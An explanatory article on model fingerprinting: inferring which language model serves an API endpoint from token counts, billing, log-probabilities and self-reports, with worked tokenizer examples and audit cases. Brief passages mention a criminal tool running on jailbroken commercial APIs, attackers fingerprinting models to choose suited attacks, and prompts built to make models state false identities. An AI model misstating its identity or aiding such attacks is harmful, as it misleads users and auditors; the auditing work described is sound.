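# Identifying a Model Family from Tokenizer, Log-Probability and API Signals

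## What an API gives away about the model behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Most people who use one don't have a copy of it and instead reach it through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a message from another program over the internet and returns a reply, usually for a fee. The request includes the name of a model, but nothing in the exchange proves that the named model produced the reply, and many chat products don't name a model. Model identification, which researchers also call fingerprinting, means inferring the model from its replies and the technical data that come with them.

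Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to models run by other companies. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a poet", and compared the answers with profiles of 94 known models. The answers from 92 endpoints matched the listed model. One endpoint listed as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4. It also identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three samples and billed for exactly as many input tokens (the numbered units of text a model reads) as Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint by 20 October 2026. Of the other three mismatches, one looked like the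 claimed model with its reasoning mode switched off, and two remain unresolved.

Buyers can use such checks to test whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 187 research papers that had relied on 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check. Other people want to identify the unfinished models that developers sometimes release on OpenRouter under invented names to collect feedback. Pony Alpha appeared there in February 2026, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that it was part of GLM-5, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Investigators want to know whether a misused tool runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or on a closed one, whose developer can cut off access. The creator of Xanthorox,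 a criminal hacking assistant, advertised custom-built models and no third-party APIs, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Google found that the tool used jailbroken commercial APIs, and Tom's Hardware names Gemini among the models. Attackers can also use these techniques to infer a hidden model and then pick attacks that suit it, as Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) note in *AdaptPrint*.

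### Why the model's own answer is weak evidence

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is, but a model has no built-in record of its identity. It generates its answer to "Who are you?" like any other answer, from patterns in its training text and from any instructions that precede the question. Training text contains many mentions of ChatGPT and its rivals, and some of that text was written by those systems, so the most probable name can easily be wrong. An operator (whoever runs the server, who may not be the model's developer) can also write a name into the instructions, and the model will usually repeat it.

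Models often misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found that seven did so. One case they collected was Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. When they compared the confused models' outputs with one another, the outputs differed, and they attributed the errors to hallucination rather than copying. A wrong name is therefore not proof that a model is resold. *Just Ask* (2026) reported that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI.

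How a model is asked about its identity makes a large difference to its answer. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid identity questions inside stories, puzzles and images and followed up as many as three times. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a false identity outright in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6. Krishna and Jain designed these prompts to cause mistakes and expect models to do adequately under direct questioning, so the figures measure how easily a model can be led to misidentify itself, not how often it does so in ordinary use.

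Some evidence supports asking a model what it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before replying) gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name. Pony Alpha correctly identified itself as GLM under certain prompts, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. But an auditor cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is correct or confabulated. One endpoint in Parikh's audit, sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, named DeepSeek in its replies while its visible reasoning listed the instruction "You are a large language model, trained by Google". It is still unknown which model produced those replies.

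### From the user to the server

The technical figures that an API returns with an answer are better evidence of the model behind it than the answer's text. A wrapper is anything that sits between the user and the model's own API, such as a chat product. It may withhold all of these figures, which rules out many identification tests. It may also add instructions, refuse some questions or trim the reply, which makes the text harder to interpret. Li, Zhang and Meng point out that a service's instructions and sampling settings can change its replies so much that a fixed set of test questions yields two different fingerprints for one model.

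The wrapper may send the request to a gateway, which picks a provider. This stage can reveal the provider's name, if the gateway discloses it, and the usage figures, which are the counts of input and output tokens that an API returns with a reply or bills for. A gateway can route the same model name to different machines. When Parikh called Llama 4 Maverick ten times without choosing a provider, four of the calls returned the token counts of the endpoint that was serving Gemma 4. Chen (2026) warns in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* that a gateway could also easily rewrite the usage figures.

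The operator's server software sets the maximum length of a request, writes the error messages and assigns identifiers to replies, and each of these can point to a particular operator or serving program. The operator also chooses the numerical precision at which the model runs and whether to leave reasoning on. Some servers drop the model's text whenever it calls an external tool and return only the structured call. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) regard this as a serious problem for any test that depends on prose.

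A server or gateway may also insert a hidden prefix, which is text that the caller did not send and cannot see. Through OpenRouter, the date question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Parikh found the same surplus of 1,235 tokens on every message sent to Grok 4.7. From the second call onward, 1,152 input tokens came from a cache, so the added text did not change between calls. The billed count gives only a lower limit on the amount of hidden text. GPT-5 and four other models stated the correct date, which they could not have known from training, yet the question was billed as 11 or 12 tokens, so somebody had supplied the date without charging for it.

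The network takes one continuous sequence, so the server has to mark who is speaking. It does this with a chat template, which wraps each message in fixed text and control tokens. Control tokens are reserved for structure. One might open the user's turn, another close it, and a third open the turn the model is about to write. These additions count as input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts the official templates would give, and 44% did not match. In some of these cases the provider had injected its own instructions.

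### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

The tokenizer is the program that cuts the wrapped text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Most developers now build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats.

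In a sample where "low" occurs five times, "slow" three times and "lot" twice, the pair *l*+*o* occurs ten times, more than any other, so the first merge creates *lo*. This splits the words as *lo w*, *s lo w* and *lo t*. The most common pair is now *lo*+*w*, which occurs eight times, so the second merge creates *low*. If training stops there, the tokenizer splits "slow" into two tokens (*s*, *low*) and "slot" into three (*s*, *lo*, *t*).

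A second developer uses a sample with "slot" five times, "slip" four times and "pot" three times. The most frequent pair is *s*+*l*, with nine occurrences, followed by *o*+*t* with eight. This tokenizer cuts "slot" into two tokens (*sl*, *ot*) and "slow" into three (*sl*, *o*, *w*), the reverse of the first tokenizer's counts. Both tokenizers learned two merges, but someone who saw only the token counts for these two words could tell them apart.

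Tokenizers usually start with the 256 byte values, so that they can encode any text, and then learn tens or hundreds of thousands of merges. Developers settle the vocabulary before they train the network, because the network holds a separate set of numbers for each token, and changing the vocabulary later means retraining at least part of the model. The vocabulary therefore tends to stay the same when a model is renamed, given new instructions or moved to another host.

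This kind of count was the deciding evidence in the Maverick case. On three test messages, the suspect endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as Gemma 4's own providers. Genuine Maverick endpoints charged for 15, 40 and 21, which is 5, 3 and 3 fewer. A fixed hidden prefix in front of the real Maverick would not explain these differences, because it would have added the same number of tokens each time.

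### Logits, softmax and log-probabilities

The tokens enter the network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set. At each step the network computes an internal vector, whose length is the hidden dimension, and derives from it one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_V$ of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens into probabilities that add up to one:

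$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of $p_i$. A vocabulary of only three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Token | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| red | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| green | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, here 2.408, so the differences between logits are preserved. An API that returns log-probabilities therefore exposes much of the network's numerical output. That output depends on the weights, so two models with the same vocabulary will normally assign different values to the same token in the same context.

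The server then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. It repeats this until the model produces a control token that ends the turn or the reply reaches its length limit. Before the softmax step, the server divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "blue" in the table rises from 0.665 to 0.867. At temperature zero, the server always takes the top token, which should make replies repeatable, but differences in hardware and software still cause some variation. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put short questions to 165 models at temperature zero and found that the answer was constant for 90.4% of question-and-model combinations within one provider, and for 84.5% with providers pooled.

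Many APIs return text without log-probabilities. An auditor can still estimate the underlying probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, as Parikh and Bruckner in effect do. Using 40 one-word answers, Parikh picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. Direct access to log-probabilities gives finer measurements with fewer requests.

### Four meanings of "the same model"

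A claim that two services run the same model can mean that they share a tokenizer, a set of weights, a developer or an operator. In practice, two services may share one of these without sharing the others, and many disputed findings use evidence of one to draw a conclusion about another.

A shared tokenizer is the weakest technical link between two models. Mistral's API bills the same token counts for Mistral Small 3.2 and the later Mistral Small 2603, so token counts could not show which of the two was answering under the older name. Most buyers have shared weights in mind, but the same weights can behave differently under different settings. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 answered like the earlier Kimi K2, and so did three other K2.5 endpoints once Parikh turned their reasoning off. The first endpoint was probably running K2.5 with reasoning off, though its answers alone cannot rule out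 K2 sold under the newer name.

A model's developer may be neither the company that sells it nor the company that hosts it. Writer sells Palmyra X5 under its own brand and, according to Parikh, has not disclosed any earlier model behind it. Bruckner found its answers about as close to those of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B as two halves of a single model's answers are to each other, and Parikh found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. These findings suggest but do not prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen3. Dozens of companies host the same open weights, and their copies do not always behave alike. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same named model, and ten pairs were farther apart than the most similar 5% of comparisons between different models.

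Each signal bears on only some of these relations. Token counts reflect the tokenizer, plus the chat template and any hidden prefix, and Chen cautions that even a perfect match is not direct evidence that the weights share an ancestor. Log-probabilities reflect the weights. The hidden dimension can rule out a candidate whose internal vector has a different length, but unrelated models may share a length, so a match proves much less. Error messages and reply identifiers mostly provide information about the operator. Identifying the developer always depends on outside knowledge of who published a given tokenizer or set of weights, and whether anyone else has since reused it.

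## Matching a tokenizer by counting tokens

An auditor can often identify an endpoint's tokenizer from its input token counts alone. The auditor sends a set of short texts, records how many tokens each one uses, and looks for a known tokenizer that gives the same counts. The endpoint's counts also include the chat template and any hidden prefix, whose lengths the auditor doesn't know. To remove this unknown overhead, the auditor sends two messages that differ by a single string and subtracts one count from the other.

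### The procedure

1. Send a fixed base message, such as "Hello", and record the input count.
2. Add one probe string to the end of the base message, send the result, and record the new count.
3. Subtract the first count from the second. The difference is the number of tokens that the probe string adds.
4. Repeat with other probe strings, keeping the base message the same.
5. Run each candidate tokenizer on a local computer, give it the same messages, and subtract in the same way.
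6. Compare the endpoint's list of differences with each candidate's list.

*Identifying Pony Alpha*, by Dave Dean (davedean), gives a hypothetical example in which the API reports 2,014 input tokens for "Hello", nearly all of them from hidden text, and 2,018 for "Hello elephant". The extra word adds four tokens, which rules out any tokenizer that has a single token for "elephant".

The algebra is short. Let $T(x)$ be the number of tokens in a text $x$, $b$ the base message, $bp$ the base message followed by the probe string, and $h$ the number of tokens the server adds. The endpoint reports $h + T(b)$ for the first message and $h + T(bp)$ for the second, so

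$$\bigl(h + T(bp)\bigr) - \bigl(h + T(b)\bigr) = T(bp) - T(b).$$

Subtracting one count from the other cancels the hidden length $h$, whatever its size, as long as it is the same in both requests. Wang and colleagues found nine OpenRouter endpoints where each endpoint's surplus over the official template was the same on every test message. The surplus was 25 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, 12 for Mixtral 8x22B, 7 for Gemma 3n, 6 for Hunyuan A13B and one for each of the other five. Subtraction would remove the surplus in all nine cases.

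On other endpoints the count for one message changed from call to call, and subtraction can't correct for that. Wang and colleagues therefore sent each message three times. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, discards any probe string whose count changes between identical requests. One such string was counted as 105 tokens and then as 20 on the anonymous model Xi was testing, while its count on the comparison models stayed at 30. Xi applies this rule before checking which candidate fits, since dropping strings afterwards could unintentionally favour one candidate. When the endpoint is behind a gateway, the auditor should also send every request to the same provider, because Parikh's ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick reached servers with two different tokenizers.

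The requests are cheap. Xi puts a full audit at about a hundred calls and ten thousand input tokens, or a few cents. Chen limited every reply to one token, since the length of the reply does not affect the input count. Some endpoints return a normal reply without usage figures, as Google's Gemini models did for Chen through OpenRouter. Chen records these counts as missing, because treating them as mismatches would make an unmeasured endpoint look like a different model.

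A gateway may also alter the counts. Xi argues that comparing two endpoints behind the same gateway cancels any distortion that affects both alike. That is true if the gateway adds a constant, but not if it counts every message with its own tokenizer, because then all the models behind it would appear to match. A simple control is to send the same probe strings through the gateway to a model with a different, known tokenizer. If its counts match the suspect's, both sets probably come from the gateway's tokenizer.

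Step 5 requires a public tokenizer, and many endpoints don't have one. Wang and colleagues could link only 127 of OpenRouter's 358 endpoints to a published tokenizer, and 84 remained after they checked that the files and templates worked.

### Tokens that merge across the join

The subtraction gives the probe string's token count only if the string splits the same way after the base message as it does alone. The split can differ when the last characters of the base message and the first characters of the probe form a single token.

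The second toy tokenizer from the previous section, which learned the merges *sl* and *ot*, shows the problem. Suppose the base message is "s" and the probe string is "low". Separately, "s" is one token and "low" is three (*l*, *o*, *w*). Together they form "slow", which is three tokens (*sl*, *o*, *w*). Subtracting the one token for "s" leaves two for "low". An auditor who had run the tokenizer on "low" alone would expect three and wrongly reject the right candidate.

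Running the local tokenizer on the whole joined message, as in step 5, solves most of this, because the same merge then happens in both counts. Separating the base from the probe with a line break or a space also helps, since most tokenizers first split text into word-like pieces and never merge across the splits. A space usually belongs to the word after it, so "elephant" and " elephant" may be different tokens, and the local test needs the same spacing as the message sent.

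Xi's derivation assumes that the template closes the hidden text with a fixed delimiter, so that nothing before the user's message affects how it splits into tokens. If an operator instead pastes its instructions in front of the message as plain text, the last hidden characters could merge with the first visible ones. The probe string therefore goes after the base message, so that any such merge is the same in both requests. An operator might also add text after the message, so a careful auditor puts the same closing words after every probe string and in the base message. The closing words also protect against some chat templates' trimming of spaces and line breaks from the ends of a message.

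### Choosing probe strings

Ordinary English makes a poor probe. The tokenizers in common use all learned from large amounts of English and split it in similar ways. Chen's 30 test texts included Chinese, mixed scripts, source code, emoji, punctuation, whitespace, structured formats and web addresses, and Dean suggests a similar list. These kinds of text separate tokenizers for different reasons:

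- **Long runs of digits.** Developers choose a rule for splitting numbers. For a 15-digit string in Dean's test, Qwen2.5 used one token per digit, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 used five tokens in all, and GLM-4 used nine.
- **Non-Latin scripts.** A tokenizer learns long tokens only for scripts that were common in its sample. Llama 3 needed 11 tokens for a 15-character Chinese sentence that the other three split into seven.
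- **Emoji.** Most emoji take up four bytes in the standard text encoding. A tokenizer that has learned an emoji uses one token for it, and one that hasn't may use up to four.
- **Whitespace and code.** Developers who want a model to write programs often give it tokens for common indentation and punctuation, but they don't all choose the same ones.
- **Control-token strings.** The written form of a control token counts as one token where the tokenizer has it and as several where it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 counted its own start-of-text marker as one token, and the other three candidates needed 11.

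Control-token strings often produce the largest differences in token count between tokenizers, but the count also depends on the server. Some servers treat a control token typed by a user as plain text, so they would report several tokens even for the model's own marker. A low count is therefore good evidence that the tokenizer has the marker, while a high count is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

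Strings chosen by type may not separate the candidates. Dean's test included a long word, five consecutive line breaks and a run of ten letters, and all four candidate tokenizers gave the same count for each. An auditor can avoid wasted requests by searching the candidates' vocabularies first. If one vocabulary contains an entry that another lacks, the first tokenizer can usually encode that entry as one token, while the second needs at least two. The auditor collects such entries, appends each one to the base message, runs every candidate tokenizer on the result, and keeps the strings whose counts differ. Running the tokenizers is necessary because a tokenizer's rules for splitting text can prevent it from using an entry in its vocabulary.

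The next step is to pick strings that separate as many pairs of candidates as possible. The 15-digit string separates five of the six pairs, but not DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, which both use five tokens. Dean's web address took 15 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and 13 in the others, so the two strings together distinguish all four candidates. Further strings help catch errors and cases where the true tokenizer isn't on the list.

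Sending short probe strings one at a time is best, because differences in their token counts can cancel when the strings are combined. Either "slot" or "slow" alone tells the two toy tokenizers apart, but when the words are sent together, both tokenizers produce five tokens plus the space.

Short strings alone are not enough, because their token counts are small whole numbers and unrelated tokenizers will sometimes agree by chance. Xi saw this with the anonymous model Ox Alpha, which proved to be GLM-5.3-Flash. On three short questions, the count for Ox Alpha was always 75 tokens above the counts for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Step 3.7 Flash, an unrelated model. Over 20 texts, the gap to the two GLM models stayed at 75, while the gap to Step 3.7 Flash ranged from 69 to 77. Xi now requires at least one long English text and one long Chinese text in addition to the short ones.

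### The Pony Alpha test

In February 2026, Dean wanted to know whether Pony Alpha was GLM-5, which he had read Zhipu would release that month. He left out OpenAI and Anthropic because both had just released new models, and he ran four public tokenizers from Hugging Face on 17 strings. In the table below, bold marks a count equal to Pony Alpha's, and the last six rows are the strings on which all four tokenizers matched it.

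| Probe string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python function "hello_world" | 9 | **9** | **9** | 10 | **9** |
| 🦙🐴🦄 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 123456789012345 | 9 | **9** | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 中文测试文本示例 | 4 | **4** | 5 | **4** | 6 |
| Привет мир | 3 | **3** | 4 | **3** | 4 |
| A web address | 13 | **13** | **13** | 15 | **13** |
| End-of-text marker | 1 | **1** | **1** | 7 | 7 |
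| Start-of-turn marker and the word "system" | 7 | **7** | 2 | **7** | **7** |
| 大语言模型是人工智能的重要突破 | 7 | **7** | **7** | **7** | 11 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | **11** | **11** | 1 | **11** |
| GLM's two opening markers | 2 | **2** | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Hello, world! | 4 | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| indivisibility | 4 | **4** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| Five line breaks | 1 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
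| aaaaaaaaaa | 2 | **2** | **2** | **2** | **2** |
| Python function "fibonacci" | 14 | **14** | **14** | **14** | **14** |
| The quick brown fox… | 9 | **9** | **9** | **9** | **9** |

GLM-4 matched 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen2.5 matched 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched 10 each. These totals make the other three candidates look closer to GLM-4 than they were, because they include the last six strings, which all four matched. Those six could have shown that all four candidates were wrong, but they can't distinguish between them. On the other 11 strings, GLM-4 matched 10, Qwen2.5 matched five, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 matched four each.

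Only GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha on the digit string and on GLM's two opening markers. The markers are the stronger evidence because Pony Alpha used one token for each, and a developer with no connection to GLM would have little reason to reserve tokens for them. They also partly make up for Dean testing only four candidates, since any other matching tokenizer would have to contain GLM's markers too.

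The emoji string didn't match any candidate. Its three emoji take up 12 bytes, which GLM-4 encoded in nine tokens and Pony Alpha in seven. Pony Alpha's tokenizer therefore seems to have some merges that GLM-4's lacks. Dean suggested that the developer had slightly updated the tokenizer, and took this as a sign of a new model rather than a retrained GLM-4.

Zhipu AI's later technical report on GLM-5 (2026) fits this explanation. It gives a vocabulary size of 151,552 for GLM-4.5 and 154,880 for GLM-5, an increase of 3,328. Both figures are multiples of 128, so Zhipu may have rounded them up to suit its hardware, and the actual number of new tokens could differ somewhat from 3,328. The larger vocabulary also doesn't show that the new tokens include pieces of these three emoji, and Dean doesn't say which GLM-4 tokenizer file he used. Running GLM-5's published tokenizer on the same string would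 settle the question.

Dean concluded with high confidence that Pony Alpha used "a tokenizer very similar to GLM-4". He was less certain that the model was GLM-5, which he inferred from Zhipu's expected release date and reports of the model's quality. His token counts couldn't have distinguished GLM-5 from another new GLM model with the same tokenizer. Pony Alpha turned out to be GLM-5. According to Zhipu's report, a preliminary tally showed that 25% of users guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek, 10% Grok and the rest GLM-5.

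### Recovering counts from a bill

Some services show a balance but no token counts. If the price per token is known, the auditor can work backwards from the charge:

$$\text{tokens} = \frac{\text{charge}}{\text{price per million tokens}} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

At $3 per million input tokens, a charge of $0.000042 is 14 tokens.

The charge normally includes the reply as well, so the auditor should limit each reply to one token and subtract as before. GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens at its release, according to Hugging Face. A base message of 10 input tokens with a one-token reply would cost $0.0000132. Adding the 15-digit string, which is nine tokens long, would raise this to $0.0000222. The difference is $0.000009, the price of nine input tokens, because the cost of the reply cancels out. If the second reply were two tokens long, the difference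 would equal the price of 12.2 input tokens. A fractional result like this means that something other than the input has changed.

Resellers often set their own prices, which the auditor may not know. The auditor can then estimate the price per token using a string that all the candidate tokenizers split into the same number of tokens. All four tokenizers in Dean's test used nine tokens for "The quick brown fox…", so if the true tokenizer is among the four, dividing the extra charge for that string by nine gives the price of one token.

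Rounding can hide differences in token counts. Suppose a service charges $3 per million tokens and shows the balance to the nearest $0.0001. One step in the displayed balance then corresponds to about 33 tokens, more than most probe strings use. If the service keeps an exact balance and rounds only the display, the auditor can send the same message 1,000 times and divide the total charge by 1,000. Rounding in the first and last balance readings can shift the total by at most $0.0001, or about 0.03 tokens per message.

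Repeating the request doesn't help if the service rounds each charge separately, because the same rounding error occurs every time. The auditor needs a longer message instead. The digits in a hundred copies of the string, each on its own line, would take 400 more tokens in GLM-4 than in Llama 3. At $3 per million tokens, that is a difference of $0.0012, or 12 rounding steps. The auditor should run the local tokenizer on the whole block of 100 lines, since the line breaks also use tokens.

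A minimum charge has a similar effect on short messages. If the service charges at least $0.0001 per request at this price, every request of 33 tokens or fewer costs the same. Using a base message long enough to cost more than the minimum avoids this problem. The extra text doesn't affect the result, because subtraction removes it.

Caching is harder to deal with, because the service may charge less for text it has recently processed. Parikh's date question to Grok 4.7 used 1,247 input tokens, of which 1,152 were cached after the first call. If the price were $3 per million tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens, the first call would cost $0.00374 and an identical second call $0.00063. An auditor who sent the base message first and the probe second would therefore see a lower charge for the longer message. Changing the visible message can't prevent this, because the hidden prefix comes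 before it and can still be cached. It is better to repeat each message until its charge stops changing and then subtract the settled charges. Long probe strings need extra care because the cache may begin to store part of them too.

### Closed tokenizers

Some developers of closed models still publish their tokenizers. OpenAI, for example, releases vocabularies through the free library tiktoken, which the blogger Metehan used to look up individual tokens. When a developer doesn't publish its tokenizer, the reference counts have to come from the developer's own service.

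Anthropic has a separate endpoint that takes a message in the usual format and returns the number of input tokens without generating a reply, according to its *Count tokens in a Message*. The sample code in Anthropic's *Token counting* uses Claude Opus 4.8. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Token counting is in beta*, says that counting is free but subject to a limit on requests per minute. Google's Gemini API has a similar method, countTokens.

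The auditor uses such an endpoint in place of the local tokenizer in step 5, counting the base message with and without each probe string and subtracting, because the reference count also includes the message format. The requests should contain only text, since anything else adds to the count. In Anthropic's examples, a basic message came to 14 tokens and one with tool definitions to 403. The same guide describes the result as an estimate that may differ slightly from the real request's token count. A one-token mismatch is therefore not enough to reject a candidate, and the auditor should check it with an ordinary paid request to the developer's API.

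If the developer has no counting endpoint, the auditor can get all the reference counts from paid requests to the developer's own API. The auditor sends each text to both that API and the suspect endpoint, then subtracts one token count from the other. If the two services share a tokenizer and each adds a fixed amount of hidden text, the difference should be the same for every text. Chen's score is the share of texts that have the most common difference, so a perfect match scores 1. In the Maverick case, the three differences were 5, 3 and 3 tokens, which gives a score of 0.67.

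Reference counts also go out of date when a developer changes its tokenizer. Willison wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that, as far as he could tell, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. Anthropic said that the same text would use between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on its content. *Opus 4.7 tokenizer hikes tokens 1.46x, costs 40% more* reports that Willison measured increases above this range. A long set of system instructions came to 5,039 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 7,335 on Opus 4.7, an increase of 46%.

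A change this large makes it easy to tell whether a reseller is supplying the older or the newer model. Both cost $5 per million input tokens, so sending that one text would cost about 1.1 cents more on Opus 4.7, which even a heavily rounded balance would show. Text at the bottom of Anthropic's range would be useless as a probe, because its token count would be the same on both models. According to Willison, the endpoint accepts any Claude model name, so the auditor can find suitable text by running the same strings under both names.

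The new tokenizer doesn't distinguish Opus 4.7 from every later Claude model. Fast.io's *Claude Tokenizer* tells developers moving from older models to Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 to remeasure their prompts, which suggests that these models also use the newer tokenizer. GLM's vocabulary similarly grew between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, but Xi's constant 75-token gap was the same for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so token counts alone couldn't distinguish them.

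## What a token-count match proves and misses

Two endpoints that report matching token counts on many varied texts very probably share a tokenizer. An auditor usually wants to know more, such as whether the two models belong to the same family. In August 2026, Chen tested token counts for this purpose on pairs of models whose names were already known. Only half of the same-family pairs that Chen could score qualified as a match.

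### Chen's holdout study

Chen chose 24 pairs of endpoints on OpenRouter. In 12 pairs, both models had the same family name, such as Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B. The other 12 paired unrelated models, such as Ministral 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Chen sent the same 30 texts to both endpoints in each pair and ran every comparison three times, for a total of 4,320 calls.

Chen's score is the share of texts with the most common difference, or offset, between the two endpoints' input counts. If $d_i$ is the offset for text $i$, $m$ is the most common offset and $n$ is the number of texts with a count from both endpoints, then

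$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i = m],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[d_i = m]$ is 1 if the offset equals $m$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose five texts give offsets of 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7. The most common offset is 7, four of the five texts have it, and the score is 0.8.

Chen preferred this score to a correlation because a few long texts can dominate a correlation, while the score gives every text equal weight. Every tokenizer uses more tokens on a longer text, so the counts from two unrelated tokenizers rise and fall together even if the counts differ on most texts.

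Chen used one half of the pairs, the development half, to choose a cut-off and held back the other half to test it. Each half had six same-family pairs and six unrelated pairs. In the development half, the same-family pairs scored between 0.79 and 1, and the unrelated pairs between 0.27 and 0.53. Cut-offs of 0.66 and 0.79 both separated the two groups perfectly, and Chen's rule was to take their average, 0.725. Chen fixed that number before looking at the held-back pairs.

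| Same-family pair | Half | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash and GLM-5.2 | Development | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Development | 1.00 |
| Ministral 3B and 8B | Development | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 35B | Development | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 235B and 30B | Development | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Development | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.6 35B and 27B | Holdout | 0.725 or more |
| Qwen3-VL 30B Thinking and Instruct | Holdout | 0.725 or more |
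| Qwen 3.8 Flash and 27B | Holdout | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) and V4 Pro (0813) | Holdout | 0.43 |

In the development results, the Qwen3 pair scored 1 on two runs and 0.67 on the third, so an auditor who ran the test once could have missed the match. The unrelated pairs also agreed on a quarter to a half of the texts, so 15 matching texts out of 30 are no evidence of a connection.

Chen could score only six of the 12 holdout pairs. Each pair needed three valid runs, in which both endpoints returned input token counts for at least 24 of the 30 texts (80%). Rate limits blocked too many calls to GLM-5.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Google's Gemini endpoints responded but left out the input counts, and for one pair, no endpoint met the data policy on Chen's account. In total, 189 holdout calls failed and another 157 succeeded without returning an input count.

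Four of the six remaining pairs were same-family and two were unrelated. The cut-off matched only two of the four same-family pairs (50%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 85%) and rejected both unrelated pairs (100%, 95% confidence interval 34% to 100%). Two pairs are far too few to show that false matches are rare, because a test that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in three would still reject both 44% of the time.

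A lower cut-off would not have fixed the test. The DeepSeek pair's 0.43 is within the range of the unrelated development pairs, so any cut-off low enough to accept it would also accept some unrelated pairs.

Chen lists several possible causes for the two misses: a changed tokenizer, a different chat template, hidden text, different handling of models that accept images, and routing to different providers. The counts can't distinguish between them. The DeepSeek miss is stranger because V4 Flash and V4 Pro had scored 0.79 in the development half under their undated names. If the tokenizer files for two releases are public, running both on the 30 texts would show whether the tokenizer had changed.

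The misses are also errors only relative to the models' public names. Chen used those names to label the pairs and had no independent knowledge of how the developers built the models. If Alibaba gave Qwen 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B different tokenizers, the low score correctly reflected that difference, even though the models share a family name.

Most buyers have an easier question to answer than which family a model belongs to. Someone who has paid a reseller for DeepSeek V4 Pro can compare token counts from the reseller's endpoint with those from DeepSeek's own endpoint for the same release. Both should use the same tokenizer, so a low match score needs an explanation.

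### Telling a hidden prefix from a different tokenizer

When a suspect endpoint's counts differ from those of the claimed model, the way the gap behaves from text to text helps to explain it. Let $T_A(x)$ be the number of tokens the reference model's tokenizer uses for text $x$, and $h_A$ the number its server adds for the template and any hidden prefix. Let $T_B(x)$ and $h_B$ be the same quantities for the suspect. The gap between their reported counts is

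$$c_B(x) - c_A(x) = (h_B - h_A) + \bigl(T_B(x) - T_A(x)\bigr).$$

If the two share a tokenizer, the second bracket is zero for every text, so the gap stays constant. Otherwise, the gap varies from text to text because the second bracket does.

The two toy tokenizers from the first section show the difference. The first splits "slot" into 3 tokens and "slow" into 2, and the second does the reverse. Suppose the reference uses the first tokenizer and adds no hidden tokens. A suspect with the same tokenizer and a hidden 10-token prefix reports 13 and 12 tokens, a gap of 10 on both words. A suspect with the second tokenizer and the same prefix reports 12 and 13, with gaps of 9 and 11.

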